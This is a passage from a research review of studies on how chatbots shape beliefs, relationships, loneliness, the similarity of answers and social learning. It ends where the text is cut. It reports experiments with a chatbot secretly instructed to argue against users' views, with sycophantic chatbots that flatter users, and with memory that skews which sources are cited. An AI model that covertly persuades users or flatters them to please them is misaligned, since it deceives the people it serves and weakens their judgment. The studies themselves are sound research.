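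Political persuasion faded more than the correction of conspiracy theories did. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Political persuasion may fade more because people keep hearing arguments about tax or immigration from both sides, while few are likely to hear a new argument about the Apollo flag. The comparison is rough because the follow-up periods differed.

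### Eight weeks of covert argument

In nearly all these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a subject that the researchers had chosen or asked them to name. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They recruited 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot they had built with web search and voice conversation. After four weeks, some participants' chatbots began to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Other participants used an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks, and some of them then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued with them about basic income.

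Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, these effects would amount to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 1-point shift is not statistically distinguishable from zero. A review cited by Velez and colleagues gives an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations for nine trials of conversations about conspiracy theories, which is close to the effect of the open conversation.

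The covert chatbot rarely had an opportunity to bring up basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to encourage it. This can't fully explain the small effect, because the estimated effect on people who did receive the argument was still only 0.068 standard deviations. The covert chatbot's remarks were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the open chatbot.

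Timing also gave the open conversation an advantage. Its participants answered questions about basic income right after it, while people in the covert group might have read the chatbot's last remark on the subject weeks before. Among people in the covert group whose chatbot had a chance to make such a remark in the previous 24 hours, the effect was 0.099 standard deviations, about three times the group's overall effect but still less than a third of the open conversation's. If the open conversation's effect fades as effects did in the British experiments, the gap would be much smaller after several months.

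Participants had time to get used to this chatbot, and their trust in it rose slightly during the first four weeks, from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5. Even so, its few sentences about basic income were not very persuasive. Participants also found the covert chatbot somewhat more biased than the unmodified one and were less willing to recommend it. A company that tried to influence its customers this way might lose some of them for little gain.

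The experiment tested a restrained instruction about one policy, so it can't rule out stronger effects from a chatbot that slants its answers on many subjects for years. It also doesn't show that people are safe from persuasion when they raise a subject themselves. Someone who asks a chatbot whether the moon landing was real gives it an occasion to argue about the subject, which the covert chatbot lacked.

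### What people take on trust

If a chatbot corrects beliefs mainly through facts, it acts more as a source of information than as a companion. But people still have to trust that source, especially when they can't tell its true claims from its false ones. In a combined analysis of three experiments, Costello and colleagues found that each additional point of trust in AI, on a seven-point scale, was associated with a correction about 2 points larger. When chatbots argued for or against conspiracy theories, people who trusted AI more were also persuaded more in either direction, while frequent users were persuaded less.

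Participants seem to have accepted the chatbot's account of the evidence out of epistemic trust, without much of the relational motive to feel close to it. But none of these experiments measured whether participants felt a shared reality with the chatbot, and most conversations were with one the participant had never used before. A chatbot that has been someone's companion for several years might change their mind with fewer facts, or might avoid disagreeing with them at all.

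Quarrels are harder to explain this way, because a chatbot that can tell someone about the rod in the Apollo flag has no such fact about her quarrel with her sister. Even so, in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants who were criticized were less sure they were in the right than those who were supported. A reply that brings up the sister's point of view may make the user reconsider without giving her any new facts, because she can compare it with what she remembers of the quarrel.

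## Does talking to chatbots change how people rely on one another?

A woman who has just quarrelled with her sister could ring a friend instead of opening a chatbot. The friend may point out that she said much the same about her last flatmate. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* argues that friends and relatives can correct judgments distorted by a chatbot, so the greater long-term danger is that chatbots change people's relationships with them. If people find a chatbot easier to talk to, they may check fewer of their beliefs with anyone who knows them well enough to object.

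This displacement argument assumes that people tell the chatbot things they would otherwise have told a person, but they might have told nobody. It also assumes that the person would have been a better check, although friends often take each other's side. Researchers have mostly measured loneliness and time spent with others, which are poor tests of either assumption. For example, someone can have dinner with friends every week without mentioning her doubts.

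### What flattery adds

The chatbots in the paper's five studies were sycophantic, neutral or challenging versions of GPT-4o. To make the neutral version, the researchers had the model write a reply and then remove any validation from it. The challenging version pointed out flaws in the user's reasoning.

| Study | People | What participants did | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 228 | Rated the support they would want from an AI or from someone close | They wanted more understanding and validation from people, but practical advice about equally from both |
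| 2 | 391 | Discussed a personal problem with the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot | The sycophantic one gave them more understanding and validation, but no more information |
| 3 | 592 | Did the same, then imagined raising the problem with a confidant | After the sycophantic chatbot, they expected to need more effort to be understood, and felt more that they had talked enough |
| 4 | 1,364 | Had 12 conversations over three weeks with one of the three chatbots, or none | Users of the sycophantic chatbot had less of a preference for human advice than users of the neutral one |
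| 5 | 500 | Tried all three chatbots without knowing which was which | 54.6% most wanted to go on talking to the sycophantic one |

Of these measures, feeling that one has talked enough comes closest to capturing whether people check their beliefs with a chatbot instead of with other people. The effect was small (d = 0.26): a randomly chosen user of the sycophantic chatbot would feel this more strongly than a randomly chosen user of the neutral one about 57% of the time. The researchers asked only what participants expected, and didn't find out whether they later talked to the confidant they had named.

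In the three-week trial, participants discussed situations in which approval could do harm, such as wanting to end a friendship. Users of the sycophantic chatbot still preferred to ask friends and family for advice, but their preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale than that of users of the neutral chatbot. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). The researchers found no significant difference in time spent with others, how well participants felt other people understood them, or intellectual humility (the willingness to accept that one may be wrong).

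These comparisons are with the neutral chatbot, so they show the effect of flattery rather than of using a chatbot. Participants felt surer of their views with the sycophantic chatbot than with the challenging one, but not significantly surer than with the neutral one. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, the researchers tested whether flattery makes people think worse of someone they have quarrelled with. After one conversation, users of the sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than users of the neutral one did.

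Conlon and Schwardmann found that a chatbot with extra flattery was no more popular than an ordinary one. This doesn't contradict the majority preference for the sycophantic chatbot, which was compared with a neutral one.

### Whom people choose next time

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to recall an emotional experience and say whether they would rather share it with a chatbot or another participant. In two experiments, they then randomly assigned people to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other, regardless of preference. People rated the chatbot above the human listener only if they had wanted a chatbot. Yet 70.1% of those who talked to the chatbot chose AI for a future conversation, compared with 45.5% of those who talked to a person.

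Talking to a person seems to have changed people's preferences more than five minutes with a chatbot did, though the results can look as if the chatbot drew people away from one another. The group sizes that Shi and colleagues report imply that 68% of those who talked to a chatbot had wanted one beforehand, and that share rose by only about 2 percentage points. Among those who talked to a person, the share who wanted a chatbot fell from 62% to 45.5%. The study had no group that talked to nobody, so we can't tell how much preferences would have changed anyway.

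Fear of judgment may explain the fall. Participants expected a person to be much more judgmental than a chatbot, and this expectation was one of the best predictors of their choice. After the conversation, they rated their human partner as far less judgmental than they had expected (d = 1.02). The partners were told to be supportive, so a friend might be harsher. But if people overestimate how harshly others will judge them, someone who takes all her troubles to a chatbot won't find this out.

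Shi and colleagues also analysed a four-week trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned the kind of topic. Participants could say they would choose AI, a human or both to talk about personal issues. Among people who discussed personal topics, such as what they were most grateful for, the share who would choose AI rose from 32% to 43%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 83% to 72%. Neither share changed much among people who discussed impersonal topics, such as how history shaped technology. Personal conversations therefore seem to have caused the shift, although it was in what people said they would do, and most would still choose a human.

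The same trial gives much less reason to think that the type of conversation affects loneliness. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions, which included text or voice as well as the topic. People who chatted for longer ended up lonelier and socialised less, but they chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have led to heavier use. An earlier version of the paper reported that voice users were less lonely than text users after adjusting for time spent chatting. That adjustment can mislead, because being assigned a voice chatbot made people chat for longer. Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether daily use itself makes people lonelier.

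People's habits may also change gradually through ordinary chatbot use. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), an analysis of donated chat logs, found that people increasingly treated the chatbot as a companion and told it more about themselves. The logs can't show whether they told their friends less.

### Loneliness and company

Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, randomly assigned half of their French participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. By the end, the AI group was lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the other group, and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the study had 12,365 participants and that the chatbot group also spent less time with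 friends and family.

This is strong evidence that the assignment did some harm, but the harm may be slight. According to its plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), the experiment could detect effects as small as 0.06 standard deviations. The control group had no daily task, and someone who reflects on her worries every day for a month may start to brood even if she writes them in a notebook. Fréget told Fortune that a chatbot might reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, leaving someone less inclined to call a friend. The planned outcomes include loneliness, meals alone and meetings with friends, but not whom people consulted about their beliefs.

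UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes an experiment with 296 first-semester students. Every day for two weeks, students texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot was no more effective than the journal.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to ten minutes a day of either Replika or word games. After three weeks, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, a measure that covers belonging and satisfaction with one's relationships. This doesn't contradict the French result, because only 155 people finished and the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.45 standard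 deviations or larger.

Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike reported that it had affected their relationships more, mostly for the better. This is only a correlation, because Guingrich and Graziano didn't assign how humanlike Replika seemed. These participants' social health scores were no different, so they may have been describing their feelings about Replika more than any change in their friendships. The experiment didn't measure belief checking.

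Chatbots can relieve loneliness for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as well as talking to another person. But someone who talks to a chatbot instead of going out could feel better that evening and still be lonelier a month later.

Studies that follow people for longer have trouble separating cause from effect. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and reached 439 of them again after about a year. At follow-up, those who were more engaged with chatbots spent less time with people in person and had lower well-being. But the researchers measured engagement and time with people in the same follow-up survey, so either could have come first.

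*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. More social use of chatbots predicted more emotional isolation, which was measured with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not predict feeling less connected later.

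### People with few confidants

Talking to a chatbot displaces a human conversation only if that conversation would otherwise have happened. In Elon University's survey, one respondent said they could cry to AI "instead of bothering my husband and my friends and family", which sounds like displacement. Another talked to AI about relationships because they didn't like to gossip, and might otherwise have said nothing. An autistic respondent used AI to interpret conversations and plan replies, so it was helping them talk to people.

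Technology can also put isolated people in touch with others directly. Bennett (2026), in *The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness*, describes a study in which 34 people over 50 who lived alone received Amazon Echo voice assistants. Their loneliness fell slightly over three months, and fell more among those whose device had video. One man used his to call a niece he hadn't seen for a long time, and his pleasure probably owed more to her than to the device. The Echo isn't a chatbot of the kind most of this research covers, but Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older adults used an AI chatbot and reported less loneliness.

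People who turn to AI for emotional support are not all isolated. A survey by the French research centre Crédoc found that 23% of people under 40 in France use AI as a psychological support, friend or romantic partner. Users of emotional AI have more active social lives than average, yet still feel lonely. They have friends who could challenge their beliefs, but the survey does not show whether they still discuss those beliefs with them.

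### Taking the chatbot away

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, tested displacement by taking AI away from people who already used it. They randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and a browser extension blocked the main services. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, not company.

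Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, and the two-week group reported seeing more people in person (by 0.18 standard deviations). The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the ban ended.

The researchers also asked the two-week group how their social interactions had changed. About 42% of the answers described little or no change, but 7.7%, probably from about 20 people, mentioned turning to other people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. More may have done so without mentioning it, since the question was about social life in general. Even so, these answers are the most direct evidence of displacement in any of these experiments.

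Participants knew what they had given up, so some may have made a special effort to see people. Also, 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for this difference, but no adjustment can fully rule out that the people who dropped out differed from those who stayed.

Together with the French experiment, this is fairly good evidence that chatbots displace a little human contact. The evidence that they displace human validation is much weaker. Zhao and colleagues' examples include asking relatives for recipes and brainstorming with coworkers, where people mostly supply information or ideas rather than confirm or dispute a belief.

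Losing such small exchanges could still indirectly reduce how often people check their beliefs with one another. Someone who calls her mother for a recipe may also mention a quarrel with her sister, and her mother may tell her she was unfair. If she gets the recipe from a chatbot, that conversation may not happen. None of these experiments recorded which beliefs people stopped discussing with others, or whether the others would have disagreed.

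## Do chatbots make people's views more alike or drive them apart?

As people take more questions to chatbots instead of to one another, it matters more whether chatbots tell everyone the same thing. People's views may become uniform if a billion of them consult a handful of similar systems. But if each system adapts to its user, people may lose the common ground they need to disagree productively. Both worries assume that people adopt what they read, but researchers know much more about the answers chatbots give than about what a population comes to believe after reading them.

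### How similar are the answers?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended questions to more than 70 language models, 50 times each. They measured how similar the replies were using software that turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists. Identical texts score 1, while replies to unrelated questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, a model's replies to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8. Replies from different models to the same question averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly compared it to a river.

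These scores exaggerate the sameness, because any two answers to one question share a subject and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, examined pairs of replies that answered the same question with different ideas, and 20% to 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored that high two to three times as often, so the shared question explains only part of the similarity. In a new sample of 750 metaphors from 15 more recent models, 80.5% compared time to a river. But time was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, and neither team asked people for metaphors, many of whom might also have chosen a river.

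Both teams tested models that had no information about the user. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 800 people paste the same questions into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts. Tesla appeared in 93% of the company recommendations generated without user information, but in only 35% of those given to real users. Replies to real users were more varied on all nine recommendation questions.

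Some of that variety may come from other features of the finished products, such as hidden instructions. But the models' replies also became more varied when the researchers only added invented user profiles, so information about the user can have this effect. Users also received different answers to the same medical exam questions, including all four options on one question. The researchers chose these questions because the models already answered them inconsistently, so this result doesn't show how often users get different answers about settled facts.

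### Writing with an AI assistant

Experiments on writing provide evidence that AI can pull people's beliefs in one direction. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments, with 2,582 participants in total, in which an assistant offered autocomplete suggestions that favoured one side of an issue. The issues included the death penalty and whether felons should be allowed to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. People who used the assistant ended up closer to its position. Most of them didn't notice the slant, and warnings before or after the task made no difference.

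The suggestions had less influence when people only read them as fixed text, so part of the effect seems to come from building the assistant's view into one's own writing. This resembles the saying-is-believing effect, although these writers weren't adapting to an audience. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes a possible mechanism, in which writers start to evaluate and elaborate on the ideas on the screen instead of searching their memories for ideas.

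If millions of people wrote with an assistant that had one slant, their views could converge. But the researchers built this slant in on purpose. Ordinary assistants would have the same effect only if they shared a slant on an issue, and a weaker slant would probably move people less.

AI can also change what readers think a writer believes. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs about political issues and then edit an AI-written version until it reflected their opinion. Participants changed the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own 63% of the time. Other people then read the paragraphs without knowing which ones AI had helped write. On scales from 0 to 100, they judged the writers 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident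 when AI had helped.

They also judged the writers to be more alike on 22 of 29 measures. For example, the AI added the most confidence to the writing of people who had sounded hesitant, which shrank the differences between writers. The AI therefore made people sound both more alike and more extreme. Someone who relies on such posts to learn what others think would overestimate how strongly the writers hold their opinions, even if no writer had changed her mind. Telling the AI to preserve the writer's position did not significantly reduce the exaggeration.

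### Moving together without becoming alike

Chatbots may also influence which considerations people find important, even when they don't take a side. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 Americans to advise strangers on three dilemmas. In one, a man had to choose between a better job in another city and staying where his partner wanted to live. Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma. For the second, 150 participants talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend a decision or promote any value. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. After advising on each dilemma, participants filled in a questionnaire about their values.

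People who talked to a chatbot gave more priority to personal concerns, relative to social ones, than those who read the summary (d = 0.37 to 0.51). The change came mainly from values related to achievement and power, and participants did not report a comparable fall in concern for others. The change was similar for all three chatbots and had disappeared by the next dilemma. The conversations took about four minutes longer than the reading, so the extra time might explain some of the difference.

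People can shift in the same direction without becoming more alike. If one person moves from 30 to 40 on a scale and another from 60 to 70, they are still 30 points apart. Rahman and colleagues detected no convergence in which values participants ranked highest or in the advice they wrote, but with only 50 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest one. Each person's advice did resemble their own conversation, in words and ideas, more than it resembled someone else's conversation with the same chatbot about the same dilemma.

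### What a chatbot remembers about its user

A company can personalise a chatbot without training a separate model for each customer. The software can save notes from earlier conversations and add some of them to the text the model works from, usually out of the user's sight.

Users seldom write these notes themselves. CJR's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) describes a study of 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries from 80 people, in which the system had created 96% of them without an explicit request. What ChatGPT saves can be hard to predict. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), it took eight prompts to get a fictional user's views on abortion into ChatGPT's memory, but her support for gun control was saved on the first try.

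*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) tested whether access to a user's chat history changes how a model explains politics. Participants compared explanations of ten political topics, written with and without their own chat histories, and rated how closely each matched their views. According to CJR, the researchers found that models with access to the histories could mirror a user's politics, though only 38 people took part.

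A user's wording can have a similar effect even when the chatbot has no memory of the user. Asking about "illegal aliens" rather than "undocumented immigrants" can hint at the user's political views. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports that swapping contested terms like these reversed which side a model supported in 16.9% of paired questions for open-weight models, which anyone can download, and in 4.2% for closed models.

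*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) tested whether memory also changes which sources people see. Hagar asked six models from OpenAI and Anthropic five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. Every model had the same ten search results for each question, and Hagar varied only a short memory about the user.

| Memory about the user | Change in the sources cited |
|---|---|
| Keeps a houseplant on their desk | None detected |
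| Likes to read a named publisher | The publisher was among the first three sources in 33 to 39 more answers per 100 |
| Is a Republican | A right-leaning source replaced a left-leaning one in about one answer in five |
| Is a Democrat | A small shift to the left, not statistically significant |
| Is a college professor or a real estate broker | No significant shift |
| Distrusts the mainstream media and is developing a theory about the election's integrity | A shift to the right as large as for Republicans, and 6 more answers per 100 that cited a misleading article |

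Most of the increase in citations of misleading articles came from Claude Opus 5.5, which cited them in 54% of its answers with the last memory and 24% without it. OpenAI's three models never cited them. Hagar counted citations, not claims, and an answer may cite an article to rebut it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that two people can get different sources for the same question, but not that they get different facts. Hagar also used an open-source test system, and a commercial chatbot that has saved many notes about someone might give each note less weight.

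### Asking Grok in public

Most conversations with chatbots are private, but on X, formerly Twitter, anyone can tag the chatbot Grok in a public thread, and its reply appears there for others to read. In the first six months, the most common message to Grok was "is this true?", according to Indicator.

People often consult chatbots in the middle of an argument. In *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues analysed 41,735 interactions with Grok from late 2025 and classified 21.7% as fact-checking. Fact-checking was more common deep in a thread than at its start. In some disputes, Grok acted as what they call a "truth arbiter", deciding a question that several users contested. In others, one user used it as an advocate for their side.

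Professional fact-checkers are an imperfect standard for judging Grok's accuracy, because they often disagree. Renault, Mosleh and Rand, in *@Grok Is This True?*, found that Grok's verdicts on 100 posts matched those of fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers matched one another 64% of the time. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, cite later figures from the same project, based on 188 posts, of 57.9% for Grok and 59.3% for the fact-checkers. On those figures, Grok agreed with a professional almost as often as another professional did, but it still disagreed more than 40% of the time. Fast-moving news may be harder still. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes Grok's difficulties when fake footage and recycled videos were spreading widely on X.

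The verdict also depends on which chatbot people ask. Perplexity, a rival, answers questions on X too. When both chatbots had rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one rated it true and the other false.

Grok can nevertheless help when people doubt things that are true, a problem that other fact-checking largely neglects. Wack and Warren examined 19,042 posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict and found that it judged 51.4% to be true. Professional fact-checkers publish few "true" verdicts. Volunteers in X's Community Notes program can record that a post is accurate, but X doesn't display those notes under the post. In a smaller sample, Perplexity agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts, excluding posts Perplexity couldn't resolve. That agreement is some reassurance, though different models often make the same mistakes.

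*@Grok Is This True?* reports that people who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the opposite was true of Perplexity. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, reading a chatbot's fact-check made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. But Republicans and Democrats reacted differently when told that the fact-check came from Grok. Naming Perplexity did not produce this split.

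A chatbot's public verdict can bring people closer together on the facts, but less reliably if some of them think the chatbot belongs to the other political side. If people choose chatbots by their politics, the chatbots could also change when companies train them on feedback from their own users. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) explores this process with a computer model.

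### Private answers and common knowledge

A public answer can have an effect that the same answer given privately can't. For example, two tenants are bothered by a hum, and each will complain to the landlord only if she is confident that the other will too. If a chatbot tells each of them privately that the noise is above the legal limit, neither knows that the other knows, so neither complains. If they instead read it together on a notice in the hallway, each knows that the other knows, and that the other knows she knows, so each has much better reason to expect the other to complain.

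Philosophers and economists call a fact common knowledge when everyone in a group knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. People don't have to think through each level, because an event they can see one another seeing establishes all of them at once. A Grok reply can be such an event for the people in a thread, but a private reply can't, even if a million people receive the same one, because none of them can see the others receive it.

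Personalisation makes the problem worse, because users may wrongly assume that others got the same answer. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) predicts, but does not show, that shared reality and common knowledge may erode if everyone uses a differently personalised system, and it proposes limits on personalisation. People can also turn a private answer into common knowledge by talking about it, as the tenants could if they met on the stairs, but they will have fewer chances to do so if chatbots replace some everyday conversation.

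A public reply makes it common knowledge that Grok gave a verdict, but not that the verdict is right. Most of these replies also reach few people, not many more than a private chat would. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied 169,137 exchanges from the spring of 2025 and found that the median reply had 44 views and no likes or responses. Mei and colleagues checked replies after 48 hours and found that half had 20 views or fewer.

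Community Notes are better suited to creating common knowledge, because they appear on the post itself. X displays a note only when volunteers with different rating histories agree that it is helpful, so a reader also learns that people who often disagree have accepted it. But notes are slow to appear and rare. Wack and Warren found a displayed note on only 3.3% of the posts that people had asked Grok to check.

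Grok may be reducing the number of these notes. Indicator describes a working paper by Zhou and Hou in which the numbers of notes, contributors and ratings fell below their expected trend in the three months after Grok's launch. Bobek and colleagues found no significant link between how many times people asked Grok about a post and whether the post received a helpful note. Both findings could be right if some volunteers left the programme instead of avoiding posts that Grok had checked.

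AI can also help a group write a statement that all its members see. In 2024, Tessler and colleagues introduced the Habermas Machine, which does this for political questions. Each member of a small group writes down an opinion. A language model drafts several possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The group criticises the statement with the best combined predicted ranking, and the system revises it. In experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views tended to move closer together.

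Participants in such a group know that the others have read the same statement and had a chance to object to it, which a private conversation with a chatbot can't offer. AI can also be useful without bringing people's views together. In an earlier experiment by Argyle and colleagues, a language model suggested ways to rephrase messages during arguments about gun control. The conversations improved, although people's views on the policy did not systematically change.

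### Which effect has better evidence?

The evidence that chatbots make people's views more alike is stronger for everyday decisions and questions with a correct answer than for values. Conlon and Schwardmann measured people's choices, not just the chatbot's replies, and found that people with opposite leanings moved closer together. The writing experiments found that AI can also shift opinions on social issues in one direction, but they used an assistant that the researchers had deliberately slanted. The shift in values was brief and did not make people detectably more alike.

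Chatbots can give different people different answers about politics, but it is not clear that this drives their beliefs apart. In a study by Rathje and colleagues, an ordinary chatbot did not make people significantly more extreme, and in one by Velez and colleagues, a covert chatbot barely changed people's views. However, neither study tested a chatbot that had remembered its users' politics for years.

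Chatbots seem most likely to drive people apart over personal conflicts. Two sisters who have quarrelled will each give a chatbot their own version of events, so it will respond to different accounts even if it has no memory of either sister. If both get the kind of support that Cheng and colleagues studied, each may become surer that the other should apologise. Researchers could test this directly by recruiting both people in a quarrel, but experiments so far have included only one of them.

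## Can a community keep learning when its members learn through AI?

Because nobody can run an experiment on how a whole society learns over decades, economists build mathematical models of it, and other researchers study websites where people have long shared what they know. A model shows what follows from its assumptions about people and AI, but those assumptions may be wrong.

### Learning by repeated averaging

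Many models of social learning build on one that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974. Everyone starts with an estimate of some quantity. In each round, everyone adopts a weighted average of the latest estimates of the people they listen to, usually including their own. If Tᵢⱼ is the weight person i gives to person j, and pⱼ(t) is person j's estimate in round t, then

pᵢ(t + 1) = Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ pⱼ(t).

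If everyone can influence everyone else, directly or through others, their estimates normally converge on a weighted average of the starting estimates, in which people with many listeners count for more. Large groups can get very close to the truth this way, as long as nobody has too much influence.

An AI summary can change how much each person's estimate counts. Suppose three neighbours estimate how many hours a day a hum lasts. The true answer is 6, and they guess 10, 4 and 4. They don't talk to one another, but all three consult an AI system that summarises their estimates. The first neighbour writes online far more than the others, so the system gives her estimate a weight of 0.6 and theirs 0.2 each. It reports 0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.2 × 4 = 7.6. Each neighbour moves halfway to that figure, the system summarises the new estimates, and the process repeats.

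| Round | First neighbour | Second and third neighbours | AI summary | Simple average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 4 | 7.6 | 6 |
| 1 | 8.8 | 5.8 | 7.6 | 6.8 |
| 2 | 8.2 | 6.7 | 7.6 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 7.15 | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Eventually | 7.6 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 7.6 |

The neighbours agree more in every round, but the summary stays wrong by 1.6 hours. With equal weights, it would have reported 6, and the neighbours would all have ended up right.

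Each neighbour still finishes closer to the truth than she started, since the first was initially wrong by 4 hours and the others by 2. A study of individual accuracy would therefore count the AI as a success. But a simple average of the three guesses was exactly right at the start, whereas by the end every way of combining them gives 7.6, and a newcomer who hears the same answer from all three has in effect consulted only one source.

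### An AI that learns from the people it informs

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, study a fuller version in which people also talk to one another. The AI's output in round t is a(t), and m(t) is the average of people's current beliefs, weighted by how much each person counts in the training data. The output changes according to

a(t + 1) = ρ a(t) + (1 − ρ) m(t),

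where ρ is between 0 and 1. A high ρ means that the AI updates slowly. Each person then combines what she hears from other people with what she gets from the AI, to which she gives a weight of βᵢ:

pᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − βᵢ) Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ pⱼ(t) + βᵢ a(t).

Much of the paper concerns a population with a majority and a minority, where people hear more from their own group than from the other. Suppose the majority is twice as large, and two people from the same group are five times as likely to be in contact as two people from different groups. Everyone starts with equally good information, so the majority should have two-thirds (67%) of the influence on the final view. Even without AI, it gets 76%, because its members have more contacts.

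The next table shows the majority's influence once people consult an AI whose training data represent the two groups in proportion to their size. The figures come from putting these numbers into the paper's formula for the final consensus.

| Weight people give the AI | AI updates slowly (ρ = 0.9) | AI updates fast (ρ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% in both groups | 68% | 71% |
| 1% in the majority, 90% in the minority | 74% | 81% |

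The AI improves on the 76% in three of the four cases. It makes the result worse when it updates quickly and its users come mainly from the minority. In that case, members of the majority keep persuading one another, the AI soon reflects their conversations, and the minority gets most of its information from the AI. An AI that updates slowly does better because its output stays closer to what people thought before they influenced one another.

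The paper's main theorem generalises this. If the AI updates slowly enough, there is a range of training weights that improves learning however much each group relies on the AI and across a wide range of segregation. If it updates too fast, no such range exists. A fast AI that fails this demanding standard may still help a particular community, as the first row shows. The model also favours slow updating because people receive all their information at the start and nothing changes afterwards. A real system that updated slowly would preserve people's original opinions but miss new developments.

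Training data that overrepresent the majority can do harm at any speed. When the majority outnumbers the minority two to one, giving the majority more than 80% of the training weight always makes learning worse, and the harm grows as the groups become more separate. Favouring the minority is an unreliable fix. When people rely only a little on the AI, this approach helps at moderate levels of segregation but does harm at low and high levels.

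Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues also compare one global AI with several local ones, each trained on the people who have first-hand knowledge of a topic. The local systems always improve learning compared with having no AI, and replacing them with the global one makes learning worse on at least one topic. However, the global AI in the model must give each group's information the same weight in training for every topic. A real chatbot could draw mostly on doctors for medicine and on plumbers for plumbing, so the result supports specialised sources more than small systems.

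Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, ask whether errors die out or grow as they pass between people and AI. Let α be how much people magnify errors by repeating them, μ the share of information they get from AI, and δ the share of error they remove by checking. Their basic equations imply that errors die out if

(1 − δ) × [(1 − μ)α + μ] < 1.

If people magnify errors by 20% and remove 10% by checking, the left side is 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 without AI, so errors grow. If half of their information comes from AI, it is 0.9 × (0.6 + 0.5) = 0.99, and errors slowly die out. AI helps here because, in the equations, it passes errors on without magnifying them. That would not be true of a sycophantic chatbot that exaggerates its users' mistakes.

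### Belief lock-in

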